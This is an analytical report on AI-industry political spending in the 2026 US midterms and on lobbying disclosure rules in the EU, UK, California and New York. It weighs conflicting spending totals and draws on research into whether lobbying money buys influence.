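Published totals for spending on federal candidates differ. Gage counts $72.3 million up to 6 November, of which $27.9 million came from the pro-industry side and $44.4 million from groups that want more regulation. In *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, Stan (2026) reports that White's tracker shows $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The two counts may include different committees, and one may be missing late spending. For Graham's race alone, Gage found $3.2 million in FEC records and $4.8 million in press reports. The reports due on 3 December should narrow the gap.

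Outside groups spent $3.69 billion on House and Senate races (Semblen, *The 2026 midterms, analyzed*, 2026), and either total is about 2 percent of that.

Leading the Future announced much larger sums than it reported to the FEC. Its super PACs raised $50.8 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026), and $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The total was still $75.8 million in White's tracker in July. The lead committee received nothing in the third quarter. Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans gave about 99 percent of the $75.8 million.

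The remaining $64 million or so of the announced $140 million may have gone to nonprofits or consisted of pledges. Greg Brockman withdrew one large pledge, a planned second gift of $25 million. Koltai writes that FEC filings show $125 million in funding, but that is the committee's own figure for 2025, and it includes affiliated nonprofits, as NOTUS (2026) reported.

Leading the Future's network spent between $28 million and $34 million on federal candidates, depending on the count, and had just over $20 million left at the end of the campaign. These figures don't account for at least $20 million of the money it raised. Some of that money went to governors' races, including $800,000 in Kansas. The rest probably covered staff, consultants, polling and Build American AI.

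Public First Action had given $24.3 million to its three super PACs by the start of November, up from the $5.5 million that Transformer reported earlier. Its claim to have raised $80 million is much harder to check, because FEC records show only what the group gives to super PACs.

### The Campaign Legal Center's count

Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter election-money rules, reported in September that AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million before the midterms to super PACs and groups that do not disclose their donors (*The AI Industry’s Influence Operation*, 2026). The three largest gifts to Leading the Future ($75 million), Anthropic's gifts ($40 million) and the $65 million for Meta's committees add up to exactly $180 million, though the center may have calculated its figure differently.

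The center doesn't separate money for groups that favour regulation from money for groups that resist it. It counts Anthropic alongside OpenAI's executives and Andreessen Horowitz, and describes all the giving as an effort to elect candidates who will advance the donors' policies. That description conflicts with the terms of Anthropic's gift. Combining the money is a sound way to measure how much comes from people with a commercial stake in AI, but a poor guide to what it was for, because the two networks spent millions against each other.

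### What Anthropic's money may pay for

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. According to Anthropic (2026), both gifts were for the group's public education and policy work, and the group may not use them to influence the election of any federal, state or local candidate. A spokesman for the group confirmed to CNBC that the first gift was restricted. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) had reported that the money would back candidates, which conflicts with the terms Anthropic described.

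The restriction probably matters less than it seems. If Anthropic's money pays for staff, polling and policy advertisements, Public First Action can spend more of its other donations on elections. But the group could easily have kept to the terms, since its other donors had supplied up to $60 million by June, more than twice what it passed to super PACs. FEC reports can't confirm that it did, because they don't show which donors' money the group used.

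Telling policy advocacy from election work is also difficult. In July, four days before Anthropic announced its second gift, Axios reported that Public First Action was starting a $15 million project to support Republicans in the midterms. Its ads praised lawmakers who backed AI regulation, among them Byron Donalds, who was running for governor of Florida. An ad thanking a politician for a vote may count as policy work and still help him win. (Leading the Future had pledged $5 million in support of Donalds too, so the two networks were sometimes on the same side.)

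### Two readings of the gift

Anthropic may have given the money because it believes in the rules that Public First Action wants. In its July statement, it called for independent evaluation of frontier models, civil penalties for unsafe practices, and a government power to block dangerous releases. All of these would apply to Anthropic. The company also knew how government control could hurt it, because export controls had taken its models offline a month earlier. It also announced the gift, although neither it nor Public First Action had to.

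The gift could also serve Anthropic's business. The same statement supports tighter controls on chip exports and action against distillation, which would hold back Chinese competitors and companies that copy Anthropic's models. Like the Illinois bill Anthropic supported, new rules could cost its rivals more than Anthropic or make customers trust it more. White told NPR that the fight between the networks "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic".

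Both motives could be real. The power to block releases is the hardest proposal to explain as self-interest, although a company might prefer predictable rules to sudden orders. The export and distillation proposals are the easiest to explain that way, but people with no stake in Anthropic also support them, so they don't prove a commercial motive.

After its second gift, Anthropic had supplied about 40 percent of Public First Action's money, if the group's fundraising total is right. That is enough to give the company influence if it wanted to use it. But there is no public evidence that Anthropic chooses the group's candidates or policies, and none of this makes the group an arm of the company. Readers could judge the relationship better if the group named its other large donors.

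### Executives and employees who give as individuals

Brockman's donations to Leading the Future were personal, but OpenAI wasn't entirely separate from the super PAC. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, helped found it, according to Hashim and Irwin. Brockman withdrew his second gift partly because of a revolt by OpenAI staff, who evidently thought his politics affected them.

Employees of AI companies also donate against their employers' apparent interests. Staff at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave more than $2 million to the Public First super PAC in the second quarter of 2026. Because FEC records list each donor's employer, a search for OpenAI would return both Brockman's money for Leading the Future and his colleagues' money for its opponents, so a combined total would be meaningless.

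An executive's gift, such as Amodei's $1 million, is still better evidence of a commercial interest than an engineer's, because an executive usually owns more of the company and has more say in what it does. Unlike Anthropic's gift, Amodei's went to a super PAC that can spend it for or against candidates (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC*, 2026).

### The results, and what caused them

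Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. The day after the election, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, published in the newsletter Transformer, that AI didn't decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Hashim judged that the industry's PACs had failed and the safety PACs had won big. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Gage. This is compatible with Hashim's view, since an issue can matter to voters who would have chosen the same candidate anyway.

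Leading the Future lost all three of the general-election races that Gage lists as competitive, including Graham's, the only one Hashim counts as competitive. On either count, the network had mostly stayed out of close races. By late October, the two networks had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general-election races, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge 2026).

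Party seems to have mattered more than money in the Public First network's results. Four of the Democrats it backed won, while four of the Republicans it backed lost and only one, Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, is listed among the winners. The network had the same backers and cause in both parties, so the swing to the Democrats is the simplest explanation for the difference. "Won big" therefore overstates its results.

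Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together together targeted ten candidates, all of whom lost. Adding up the two groups' totals gives 11 because both targeted Jon Husted, the Republican senator from Ohio. Nine of the ten were Republicans, in a very bad year for their party. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat. The national swing can't explain his defeat, but that doesn't show that the ads caused it.

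High success rates can be just as misleading. By the end of June, 25 of the 28 candidates that Leading the Future had backed had won their primaries, but a super PAC can achieve a record like that by backing favourites. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 of the 2026 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

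The Democratic primary for New York's 12th District was the most expensive contest between the two sides. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and super PACs that favour AI safety spent about $19 million supporting him, according to Fortune (2026). Bores lost to Micah Lasher, which was the result Leading the Future wanted. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and he later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. On election night he told both camps that he wouldn't be "taking my cues from either of you".

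## Lobbying registers in the EU, the UK, California and New York

The super PAC Leading the Future opposed Alex Bores largely because of a state law, New York's RAISE Act. Lobbying on state laws is hard to find in the federal lobbying register, and the EU and the UK have their own registers. The table compares four of these state and foreign systems on the same five questions.

| | EU | UK | California | New York |
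|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who registers? | Bodies that lobby the EU institutions; the law doesn't compel them, but some meetings and passes depend on it | Only consultants who contact ministers or top civil servants for clients | Lobbyists, lobbying firms and the organisations that employ them | Lobbyists and their clients, above $5,000 a year |
| What money do they report? | Yearly lobbying costs, in ranges; non-commercial bodies give their whole budget instead | None | Payments for lobbying, each quarter | Fees and expenses, every two months from lobbyists and twice a year from clients |
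| Do they name funders? | Non-commercial bodies name large contributors | No | Lobbying coalitions name members that pay | Some nonprofits do |
| Do officials publish meetings? | Yes, senior Commission officials and members of the Parliament | Yes, ministers and top civil servants | No | State agencies log some |
| Who enforces the rules? | A joint secretariat, which can strike a body off | A registrar, who can fine up to £7,500 | The Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC) | The Commission on Ethics and Lobbying in Government |

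### The EU Transparency Register

The European Parliament, the European Commission and the Council of the EU jointly run the Transparency Register. Registration isn't a legal duty and there are no effective sanctions, as Daniel Freund (2026), a Green member of the Parliament, complains. But a lobbyist without an entry can't meet a European commissioner or get a long-term pass to the Parliament, so companies that lobby seriously in Brussels have good reason to register. The register had more than 17,000 entries by May 2026, according to Transparency International EU's *Who really has the EU's ear?* (2026).

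Each body that joins the EU Transparency Register chooses one of three descriptions, and the register's *Documents* page has a separate form for each, all updated in July 2026. Companies and trade associations promote their own interests or those of their members, and they give an estimated range for their annual spending on EU lobbying. Consultancies and law firms act for clients, and they give a range for what each client paid them. Bodies that do not represent commercial interests, which include most campaign groups, report their total budget and main types of funding, and they name anyone who gave more than €10,000 and more than a tenth of the budget. They don't have to give a figure for lobbying.

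A trade association is usually a nonprofit, but it belongs on the first form because its members are businesses. The EU's split therefore reflects commercial gain more closely than the American tax categories do, though it still relies on what each organization declares about itself.

The entry for The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, shows how much the third form can reveal. LobbyFacts' *The Future Society*, on a site that republishes the register's data, lists a 2023 budget of €1,990,992. The named contributors included DALHAP Investments Limited (€750,000), the Future of Life Institute (€365,000), the Laidir Foundation (€274,000) and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation (€155,000). Those four gifts equal about 78 percent of the budget. The McGovern gift is only 8 percent, so The Future Society seems to have named more funders than it had to. A similar American nonprofit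 could have left all of those names off the public copy of its tax return.

The entry does not show who owns DALHAP Investments, which gave the equivalent of 38 percent of the budget.

A reader also cannot tell how much of the €1,990,992 was spent on lobbying, whereas Meta's €10 million covers only lobbying. Non-commercial bodies had to report a lobbying budget until 20 September 2021, and LobbyFacts keeps the older figures. For later years, a ranking that puts a nonprofit's total budget next to a company's lobbying costs compares spending on all the nonprofit's work, including research, with spending on lobbying alone.

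Meta's €10 million, up 135 percent since 2020, was the most any technology company spent, according to *Tech giants top lobbying spending* (Pisonero Hernández, 2026). Amazon followed with €9 million and Apple with €8 million. Meta reported about $19 million to the US Congress for the first nine months of 2026 alone. The EU form that Meta files also applies to OpenAI and Anthropic. Filers must give a range for their lobbying costs but don't have to disclose anything about their investors.

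### Two totals for the technology industry

The latest total for technology lobbying spending in the EU is €73 million, from a June 2026 report by LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory, two groups that campaign against corporate influence. An October 2025 study by the same groups put the figure at €151 million. The totals differ because the two reports counted different things, not because spending halved.

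LobbyControl's *Lobby League 2026* (2026) covers only companies and industry associations that declare at least €1 million a year. These 173 organisations, from all industries, had combined budgets of €381.75 million, of which large technology companies accounted for €73 million. The figures are the budgets that companies had most recently declared. News reports describe the €73 million as spending "in 2026", but the study was published in June, too early to include a full year's spending.

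The €151 million covered the whole digital industry, including small spenders. It was up from €113 million in 2023 and €97 million in 2021, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). Companies declare their spending in ranges, and *Sharp rise in lobbying expenditure* explains that the researchers used the lowest value in each, so a declaration of €1 million to €1.25 million counted as €1 million.

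The method makes the total cautious in some respects, but it may count some money twice. The ten biggest spenders accounted for €49 million, and Euronews (2025) lists the trade association Digital Europe among them, along with several of its member companies. If those companies include their dues in their own estimates, the dues are counted twice, as they are in Washington. The list also includes Telefónica, a telecoms company, and Qualcomm, a chipmaker, so much of the €151 million may have had nothing to do with AI.

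### Who gets the meetings in Brussels

The EU system is strongest on meetings, which the US federal register doesn't record individually. Since January 2025, about 1,500 Commission officials, up from 400, have had to publish their meetings with lobbyists, and the published record includes minutes, according to Euronews (2025). In the first half of 2025, technology companies declared 146 meetings with the Commission and 232 with members of the Parliament. AI rules were often on the agenda, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*.

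A Table.Media analysis described by The Good Lobby (2026) found that individual companies had 40 percent of all meetings with commissioners' offices in 2025, trade associations 29 percent and nongovernmental organisations 16 percent. The share for nongovernmental organisations was 22 percent during Ursula von der Leyen's first term as Commission president. The figures cover meetings on every subject, not only AI, and don't show whether the Commission turned these organisations away or they asked for fewer meetings.

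Members of the Parliament record their meetings less consistently. Transparency International EU found that only slightly more than half do so in a way that readers can match to register entries. For the rest, readers have to search name by name to find out whether a visitor represented a company or a campaign group.

### The UK register and ministers' meeting lists

The UK's statutory register of lobbyists, created by a 2014 act, applies to consultants, and almost none of the organisations that lobby ministers are on it. According to the Registrar of Consultant Lobbyists' *Summary of investigation* into a former MP, anyone registered for value added tax must sign up before communicating personally with a minister or a permanent secretary (the civil servant who runs a department) on a third party's behalf and for payment.

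The government that introduced the act argued that when a minister meets a company's own employee, the minister and anyone who reads the minister's list of meetings know whose interest the employee represents, whereas a consultant's client could stay hidden. This argument is somewhat persuasive, but it holds only if the lists are complete.

In the UK, an AI company's head of policy can meet the technology secretary every month without either the company or the employee having to register. If the company pays a consultancy to write to the minister, the consultancy must register and name the company as a client. If the consultancy drafts the letter and the company signs it, nobody has to register, because the consultant hasn't communicated personally with the minister. The same rules apply to charities and their staff. Entries don't list fees, so nobody can use the register to add up what AI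 companies spend on lobbying.

Ministers' meeting lists therefore have to do most of the work. Under the ministerial code, ministers report any discussion of official business to their departments, even if it took place at a social event, and the departments publish the details each quarter, as Transparency International UK (2024) explains. Permanent secretaries' meetings appear too, but special advisers' meetings don't. (Special advisers are ministers' political appointees.)

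The lists come out months after the meetings and leave out a good deal of lobbying. The Treasury published its ministers' meetings for January to March 2026 on 25 June, almost six months after the earliest meetings, according to Unlock Democracy's *Transparency campaigners welcome new lobbying Bill* (2026). In November 2026 the Guardian reported that Palantir, a US data analysis company, had lobbied a health minister over WhatsApp about using its software on patients' records. Ministers don't have to report such messages, and this exchange became public only because a campaign group requested it under the Freedom of Information Act. The Guardian had earlier found 16 undisclosed meetings between US technology companies and the prime minister's main business aide.

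Transparency International UK's *AI lobbying of ministers up eleven-fold since 2022* (2026) counts 42 meetings about AI in official records for 2022 and almost 500 for 2025, combining meetings with UK ministers, Scottish ministers and members of the Scottish Parliament. The increase is too large to be an accident of record-keeping, but some of it must come from the low starting point, since ChatGPT came out only at the end of 2022. A meeting about hospital software might also have been labelled differently in 2022. The count treats every meeting as lobbying, including any that the minister asked for.

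Scotland has its own register, which allows a finer analysis because it records the purpose of each contact. In 63 percent of the 103 AI-related meetings there since 2022, lobbyists argued for more use of AI or more infrastructure for it. Another 9 percent of the meetings were about risks, and the rest were neutral. The same article cites a count by another campaign group, Spotlight on Corruption, of the organisations that lobbied the UK government on data centres between July 2024 and June 2026. Businesses made up 79 percent of them. Only two community groups and no environmental organisations had met ministers.

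According to a widely quoted figure, at most 4 percent of the organisations in UK ministers' meeting lists are also on the lobbying register. This means that the register adds very little to those lists, not that the other organisations lobbied in secret, since the government publishes the lists. UK lobbying is hidden only if it appears in neither the lists nor the register.

### Attempts to reform the UK rules

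In March 2026 Keir Starmer's government asked its standards adviser, the Ethics and Integrity Commission, to review the rules (*Ethics and Integrity Commission to review lobbying, disclosure and access to government*, 2026). The request followed a scandal over Peter Mandelson, whom the government had sacked as ambassador to the US.

In its 9 July report, the Commission recommended a single digital register for everyone who lobbies the government, including companies' own staff (Unlock Democracy, *Campaigners welcome blueprint to overhaul Britain's broken lobbying rules*, 2026). Lobbyists would have to register contacts with special advisers and senior civil servants as well as ministers, and officials would refuse meetings with unregistered organisations (Allott, *Cabinet Office 'should explore sanctions' for breaches of Business Appointment Rules*, 2026). The maximum fine would rise tenfold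 to £75,000 (Morning Star, 2026).

Refusing companies meetings with ministers would probably do more than the £75,000 fine, which a large AI company would hardly notice. The EU already uses this method to get companies onto its register without a law.

None of this is in force. The Ethics and Integrity Commission's October *Annual Letter to the Prime Minister on the health of ethical standards* called for faster lobbying reform. On 24 November, the Labour MP Phil Brickell wrote in Geoghegan's newsletter that the government still hadn't responded to the July report (Geoghegan, 2026). In June 2026, the Labour peer Baroness Hayter introduced a narrower private member's bill that would bring in-house lobbyists under the 2014 act (Parallel Parliament, 2026), but such bills seldom become law without government backing.

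### California's quarterly reports

In California, an organisation that pays for lobbying must report it, whether it uses its own staff or a firm. An employee counts as a lobbyist if they spend at least a third of their paid time in a month in direct contact with state officials about legislation or agency decisions. An outside consultant counts as one if they earn $2,000 or more in a month for such contact. An organisation without a lobbyist must still report if it spends $5,000 or more in a quarter to influence legislation or agency decisions.

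Each employer of lobbyists files a report with the California Secretary of State within a month of the end of each quarter. The report lists payments to in-house lobbyists, payments to each lobbying firm by name, gifts and meals for officials, and other costs of influencing the state. The last category includes advertisements urging people to contact their legislators, which federal reports filed under Method A leave out. The employer also lists the bills it lobbied on but, as in federal reports, gives a single total for all of them, so Meta's California figure would include privacy and tax as well as AI.

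California's reports fill two gaps in the federal system. A single report shows a company's payments to outside firms separately from its own costs. A coalition that members set up mainly to share the cost of lobbying must also list what each of them paid, whether or not the member "actively participates". Ordinary trade associations are exempt. The coalition that OpenAI funded in 2026 was also exempt, in effect, because it was campaigning for a ballot measure, and its money appeared in the state's campaign finance records instead.

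The reports would also help separate the state and federal lobbying of the nonprofits behind AI safety bills. In California, a bill's sponsor is usually an outside organisation that proposes the bill and campaigns for it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's tax return doesn't divide its 2024 lobbying fees between Sacramento, where it co-sponsored SB 1047, and Washington, but its quarterly California reports would show the state share. Readers could compare companies and campaigners on SB 53, the 2025 transparency law, by looking up the reports of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic and those of the bill's sponsors, which include Encode and the Secure AI Project.

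The legislature's bill analyses are a better source for organisations' positions than the lobbying reports. Committee staff write an analysis of each bill before a vote, and it normally lists the organisations that registered support or opposition. Federal lobbying reports have no equivalent. An analysis doesn't include everyone, since a company can ask for amendments without taking a formal position, but it is often the quickest way to find out which side a group with an unfamiliar name was on.

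### New York's rule on sources of funding

Unlike California, New York requires advocacy groups to name their funders simply because they lobby. The rule covers an organisation that lobbies for itself or hires lobbyists if, over a year, it spends more than $15,000 on lobbying in New York and that amount is at least 3 percent of its total spending. The organisation must name each source that gave it more than $2,500. Until 2016, the thresholds were $50,000 for lobbying spending and $5,000 for each source.

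Charities and government bodies are exempt. A social welfare organisation can also ask for an exemption if it works on a subject so contentious that its donors would probably face threats or reprisals. This resembles the exception the Supreme Court suggested for small parties in *Buckley*.

The 3 percent test exempts many of the groups in the national AI debate. Three percent of $500,000 is $15,000, so the percentage sets the threshold for organisations that spend more than $500,000 a year. If the Center for AI Safety Action Fund had spent all of its $3.58 million revenue for 2024, it could have spent about $107,000 of that on lobbying in New York before having to name any funders. A group that spent $80 million in a year, the sum Public First Action said it had raised, could spend almost $2.4 million on lobbying there. A small New York group that campaigned for the RAISE Act on a budget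 of $300,000 would have to name its funders after spending $15,000.

When a charity is paired with a lobbying group, the charity's donors also remain confidential. New York tried to change this in 2016 with a law that required charities to name their donors if the charities gave staff time or other help to a social welfare organisation that lobbied. A federal judge struck down this requirement in *Citizens Union v. Attorney General* (2019) for violating the First Amendment, but the rule on lobbying groups' own funders remained in force.

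An empty list of funders in New York is therefore weak evidence that a group has no corporate funders, because the group may be a charity or may do most of its work in other states. If a name does appear on the list, that is strong evidence of funding. Companies and their trade associations can also give to social welfare organisations, and the list is one of the few places in the US where a corporate donor to such a group might have to appear.

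### The Future of Life Institute in several registers

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an AI charity that got nearly all of its 2025 income from the Lightcone Foundation, lobbies in both the US and Europe. The US register lists it as a client of the law firm Dentons. The filings total about $450,000 up to March 2026, according to congress.wiki's unofficial summary, *Future of Life Institute*. The filings have no line for a funder like Lightcone unless it also helped to run the lobbying.

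The EU register has an entry for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which FLI says covers its activities and sources of funding. Under the EU's threshold, an entry for 2025 has to name Lightcone. The Future Society's entry lists FLI as a funder, with a gift equal to about 18 percent of The Future Society's 2023 budget. That is relevant to counting independent voices on AI in Brussels, although a gift of that size doesn't show that FLI directs The Future Society.

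In New York, FLI would have to report its lobbying costs if it lobbied there, but as a charity it wouldn't have to name Lightcone or anyone else. In the UK, its staff could meet a minister without registering, and the minister's list of meetings would give the date and a few words about the subject.

Germany requires more disclosure than any of these four systems. The Bundestag's *Future of Life Institute* (2026) entry lists FLI as a nongovernmental organisation, registered since January 2022, and includes its audited accounts. The form also has a heading for the main sources of funding, in descending order. Companies' entries have the same heading, including the Bundestag's *OpenAI Ireland Ltd* (2026), which lists OpenAI's Irish subsidiary under "other company".

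Even the fullest of these entries covers only the organisation's own finances, and no lobbying register records what a nonprofit's directors invest in. FLI says on its website that it takes no money from big technology companies or from companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, and that no donor influences its positions except Jaan Tallinn, who has been on its board from the start. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. FLI has called for a ban on developing superintelligence, which would badly hurt Anthropic, and therefore Tallinn's investment, if it became law.

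## How well reported spending measures influence

Lobbying registers record what organisations spend, not what they get for it. Spending might help an organisation get a hearing from officials, put a subject on their agenda, or get a law passed, changed or defeated. Most of the research suggests that money buys access to officials more reliably than it buys the outcome an organisation wants.

### Does the richer side win?

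Leech, Baumgartner and other American political scientists drew organisations at random from the federal lobbying register, giving those that lobbied most a better chance of selection. They asked someone at each which issue they had worked on most recently. This produced 98 issues, including trade with China and a tax on phone bills. The researchers then interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, gathered data on more than 1,200 organisations and followed the issues for four years. *Does Money Buy Power?* (2007) describes the study, and a 2009 book, *Lobbying and Policy Change*, gives the full results.

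Organisations with more money did hardly any better than the rest. The team compared each one's resources, such as its lobbying spending and campaign contributions, with how fully it achieved its goals. None of the correlations reached 0.10, and a correlation of 0.10 would mean that resources explained only 1 percent of the variation in success. The team also added up the resources on each side of an issue and found that the richer side won between 45 and 56 percent of the time, depending on which resource they counted.

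These results make a strong link between money and success very unlikely, but a modest one is still possible. The team left 33 of the 98 issues out of the comparison between sides, mostly because there was no open dispute or every side got the same result. With the remaining 65, chance alone could move the richer side's measured success rate by about 12 points in either direction, so its true rate could be 60 percent on some measures. Lobbying reports also give one total for all of an organisation's issues, so the team couldn't compare what the sides spent on each issue.

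The link is weak partly because rich and poor organisations often lobby together. Phone companies, for example, paid for an entire campaign to abolish the phone tax and recruited dozens of citizens' groups to join it. The bill had no organised opposition and passed the House with only two votes against, but the Senate ran out of time. Both the companies and the groups lost, so their very different budgets could not have predicted who won.

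Lobbying also prompts rivals to mobilise when they see a campaign making progress. An organisation may spend heavily because it fears losing, so a high total can be a sign of trouble. The status quo also has a large advantage. After four years, policy hadn't changed at all on 58 of the 98 issues.

According to the Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page recorded where 30 leading interest groups and the 10 industries that lobbied most stood on more than 2,000 opinion poll questions. Those positions predicted policy much better than public opinion did. This seems to contradict Leech and colleagues, but both findings can be right, because Leech and colleagues compared organised groups with each other, while Gilens and Page compared them with the public, most of whom have no lobbyist. Being organised may matter a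 lot, and much more than outspending other organised groups.

Wealth made a clearer difference to access. Businesses had more than twice as much support from the highest officials, such as party leaders and White House staff, as citizens' groups did. But citizens' groups (those without a business or professional interest) made up 26 percent of the leading participants in the 98 disputes, compared with 14 percent of registered organisations. Public Citizen's finding that businesses account for about four-fifths of AI lobbying may therefore understate nonprofits' role in policy disputes.

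The data are more than 20 years old. Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues return to the same issues in *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later* to ask whether the findings still hold.

### Lobbying as help for allies

Lobbyists do most of their work with officials who already agree with them. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff offered an explanation in their 2006 article *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*. Members of Congress support far more causes than they have the staff and time to pursue. A lobbyist can give a friendly office research, draft text and vote counts that its own staff would otherwise produce. This help lets the member do more for a cause without changing the member's opinion of it.

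One lobbyist told Leech and colleagues that the organisation sorted the House into 223 firm opponents, 131 firm supporters and 81 members with mixed views, and gave the counts to friendly whips, the members who gather votes. It then contacted the supporters and the members with mixed views, and the supporters lobbied their colleagues. Often, then, the person trying to change a member's mind was another member using a lobbyist's list.

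Both sides of the AI debate supply this kind of help. Encode's poll in Utah gave the sponsor of an AI safety bill evidence that voters liked the bill. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, estimated that a 10-year pause on state AI laws would save the federal government $600 billion, according to S&P Global (2025). Supporters of the pause could quote that figure instead of calculating their own.

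If the theory is right, voting records are a poor measure of influence, because a senator who votes with a company may have agreed with it all along. Lobbying would have more effect on which bills senators write and push. A small nonprofit with a committed ally could also do better than a company without one. In the study of 98 issues, the only resource that helped a side win was support from mid-level officials, such as committee chairs. The theory is less useful when few members have settled views, as in much of AI policy, because a lobbyist's research may then form opinions as well as support existing ones.

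### What a former official's connections are worth

People who used to work in government brought in 56 percent of lobbying firms' revenue between 1998 and 2008. Clients might be paying for these lobbyists' knowledge of how government works or for their connections. To separate the two, Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving door lobbyists*, studied what happened to former congressional aides when the politician they had worked for left office. The lobbyists keep their knowledge after the politician leaves, but the connection loses much of its value.

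Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found that lobbyists who had worked for a senator brought in 24 percent less revenue once that senator left office, compared with lobbyists tied to politicians of the same party and chamber who stayed. The drop was about $182,000 a year for a typical lobbyist. It was immediate and lasting, and revenue had not already been declining. The dollar figure counts the full value of every contract a lobbyist worked on, not the lobbyist's salary.

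The drop in revenue was larger when the departing politician had served on a powerful committee. Former aides to members of the Senate Finance, Senate Appropriations and House Ways and Means committees lost a lot of revenue. The estimated effect for House members in general was smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The study relies on 233 lobbyists whose former bosses left office, 88 of whom had worked in Senate offices.

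This is strong evidence that clients pay for access to particular people. It doesn't show that access changed any law, since clients may overestimate what a connection can do for them. It also covers only outside firms, because in-house lobbyists have no separate revenue to measure. Benjamin Merkel, who spent about 12 years with Senator Patty Murray, works for Anthropic directly. If the same logic applies to him, some of his value to the company depends on Murray staying in the Senate. A lobbying report may list his old job, but it doesn't show whether Murray is still in office.

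### A count of AI companies' tactics

Birhane, Angius and colleagues looked for influence in news coverage. For *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, which they presented at a conference in June 2026, they read 100 articles and found 249 instances of what they call capture, in which an industry bends regulation towards its own interests. They sorted the tactics into 27 patterns, including lobbying, political donations, bribery, funding research, hyping technology and "playing victim".

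Of the 100 articles, 25 came from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters reports published around the time of three global AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles from the forum and 3 percent of the Reuters articles. A difference that large means the totals depend heavily on who chose the articles.

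They also depend on judgement. Two people labelled each article separately, choosing exactly the same patterns for 21 of the 100 articles and no pattern in common for 35. They then discussed the disagreements until they reached a final list.

The sample is good evidence of the range of tactics journalists have described and the arguments that go with them. The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 of the 100 articles. The sample can't show whether any tactic worked, or how often companies use each one, because reporters cover what is new or scandalous and most meetings are neither. In the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, the researchers accept that they can't draw a causal link between companies' attempts at capture and citizens' loss of influence.

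Many of the patterns are legal and some are ordinary politics, so the number 249 is also not a count of wrongdoing. Advocacy nonprofits fund research, run public campaigns and hire former officials too, but the study didn't look for these patterns among them, so it can't show whether companies use such methods more than their critics do. Birhane and colleagues call their study descriptive, yet they urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, a conclusion the count alone can't support.

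### The contest over state AI laws

The attempts since 2025 to stop states from regulating AI are a useful test because one side plainly had more money. OpenAI, Google, Meta, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, President Trump and Senator Ted Cruz wanted to limit state regulation. Anthropic, nonprofits such as Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, and many state legislators opposed those limits. Anthropic outspent OpenAI on lobbying in the quarter before the first big vote, so most of the spending advantage came from the much larger budgets of Meta and Google. Their reports don't show how much of that money went to this fight.

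The table's information on the 2025 votes comes from the law firm Fisher Phillips' summary, *Congress Again Drops Bid to Block State AI Laws*. Most of its information on later events comes from Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

| When | What supporters of preemption tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A pause on state AI laws in a budget bill | The Senate removed it, 99–1 |
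| Late 2025 | A similar provision in the annual defence bill | Republicans dropped it |
| December 2025 | An executive order against state AI laws | Trump signed it without needing Congress |
| March 2026 | A White House plan asking Congress for one national standard | No law by the end of November |
| By May 2026 | Lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department over Colorado's AI law | Colorado replaced the law before any court ruled |
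| July 2026 | A proposed Federal Trade Commission (FTC) statement that federal rules can override laws like Colorado's | Still a proposal in late November |

The 99–1 vote overstates the opposition to preemption, and so the scale of the richer side's defeat. The pause's supporters had tied it to federal broadband money, and senators worried that states could lose their share of a $42.5 billion programme, according to the Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank that opposes preemption. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, had co-sponsored a compromise that shortened the pause to five years, but she then turned against it, saying it could let big technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". The think tank itself cautions that the result partly reflected how the pause was written to fit the rules for budget bills.

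Supporters of blocking state AI laws tried again within months. House Republicans were circulating new language by November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, and Trump urged Congress to add a national standard to the defence bill. Representative Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, opposed both that plan and a draft of the executive order in a letter (Matsui, 2025). When Republicans dropped the plan, Americans for Responsible Innovation credited a coalition of state lawmakers, parents, faith leaders and unions, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. The group had campaigned for that result, so it had an incentive to describe its side as broad.

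The study of 98 issues suggests a simpler explanation for both defeats. States could already regulate AI, so the opponents of preemption were defending the status quo, and defenders usually win in Congress whatever they spend. The same advantage would work against them if they wanted Congress to pass strict federal rules.

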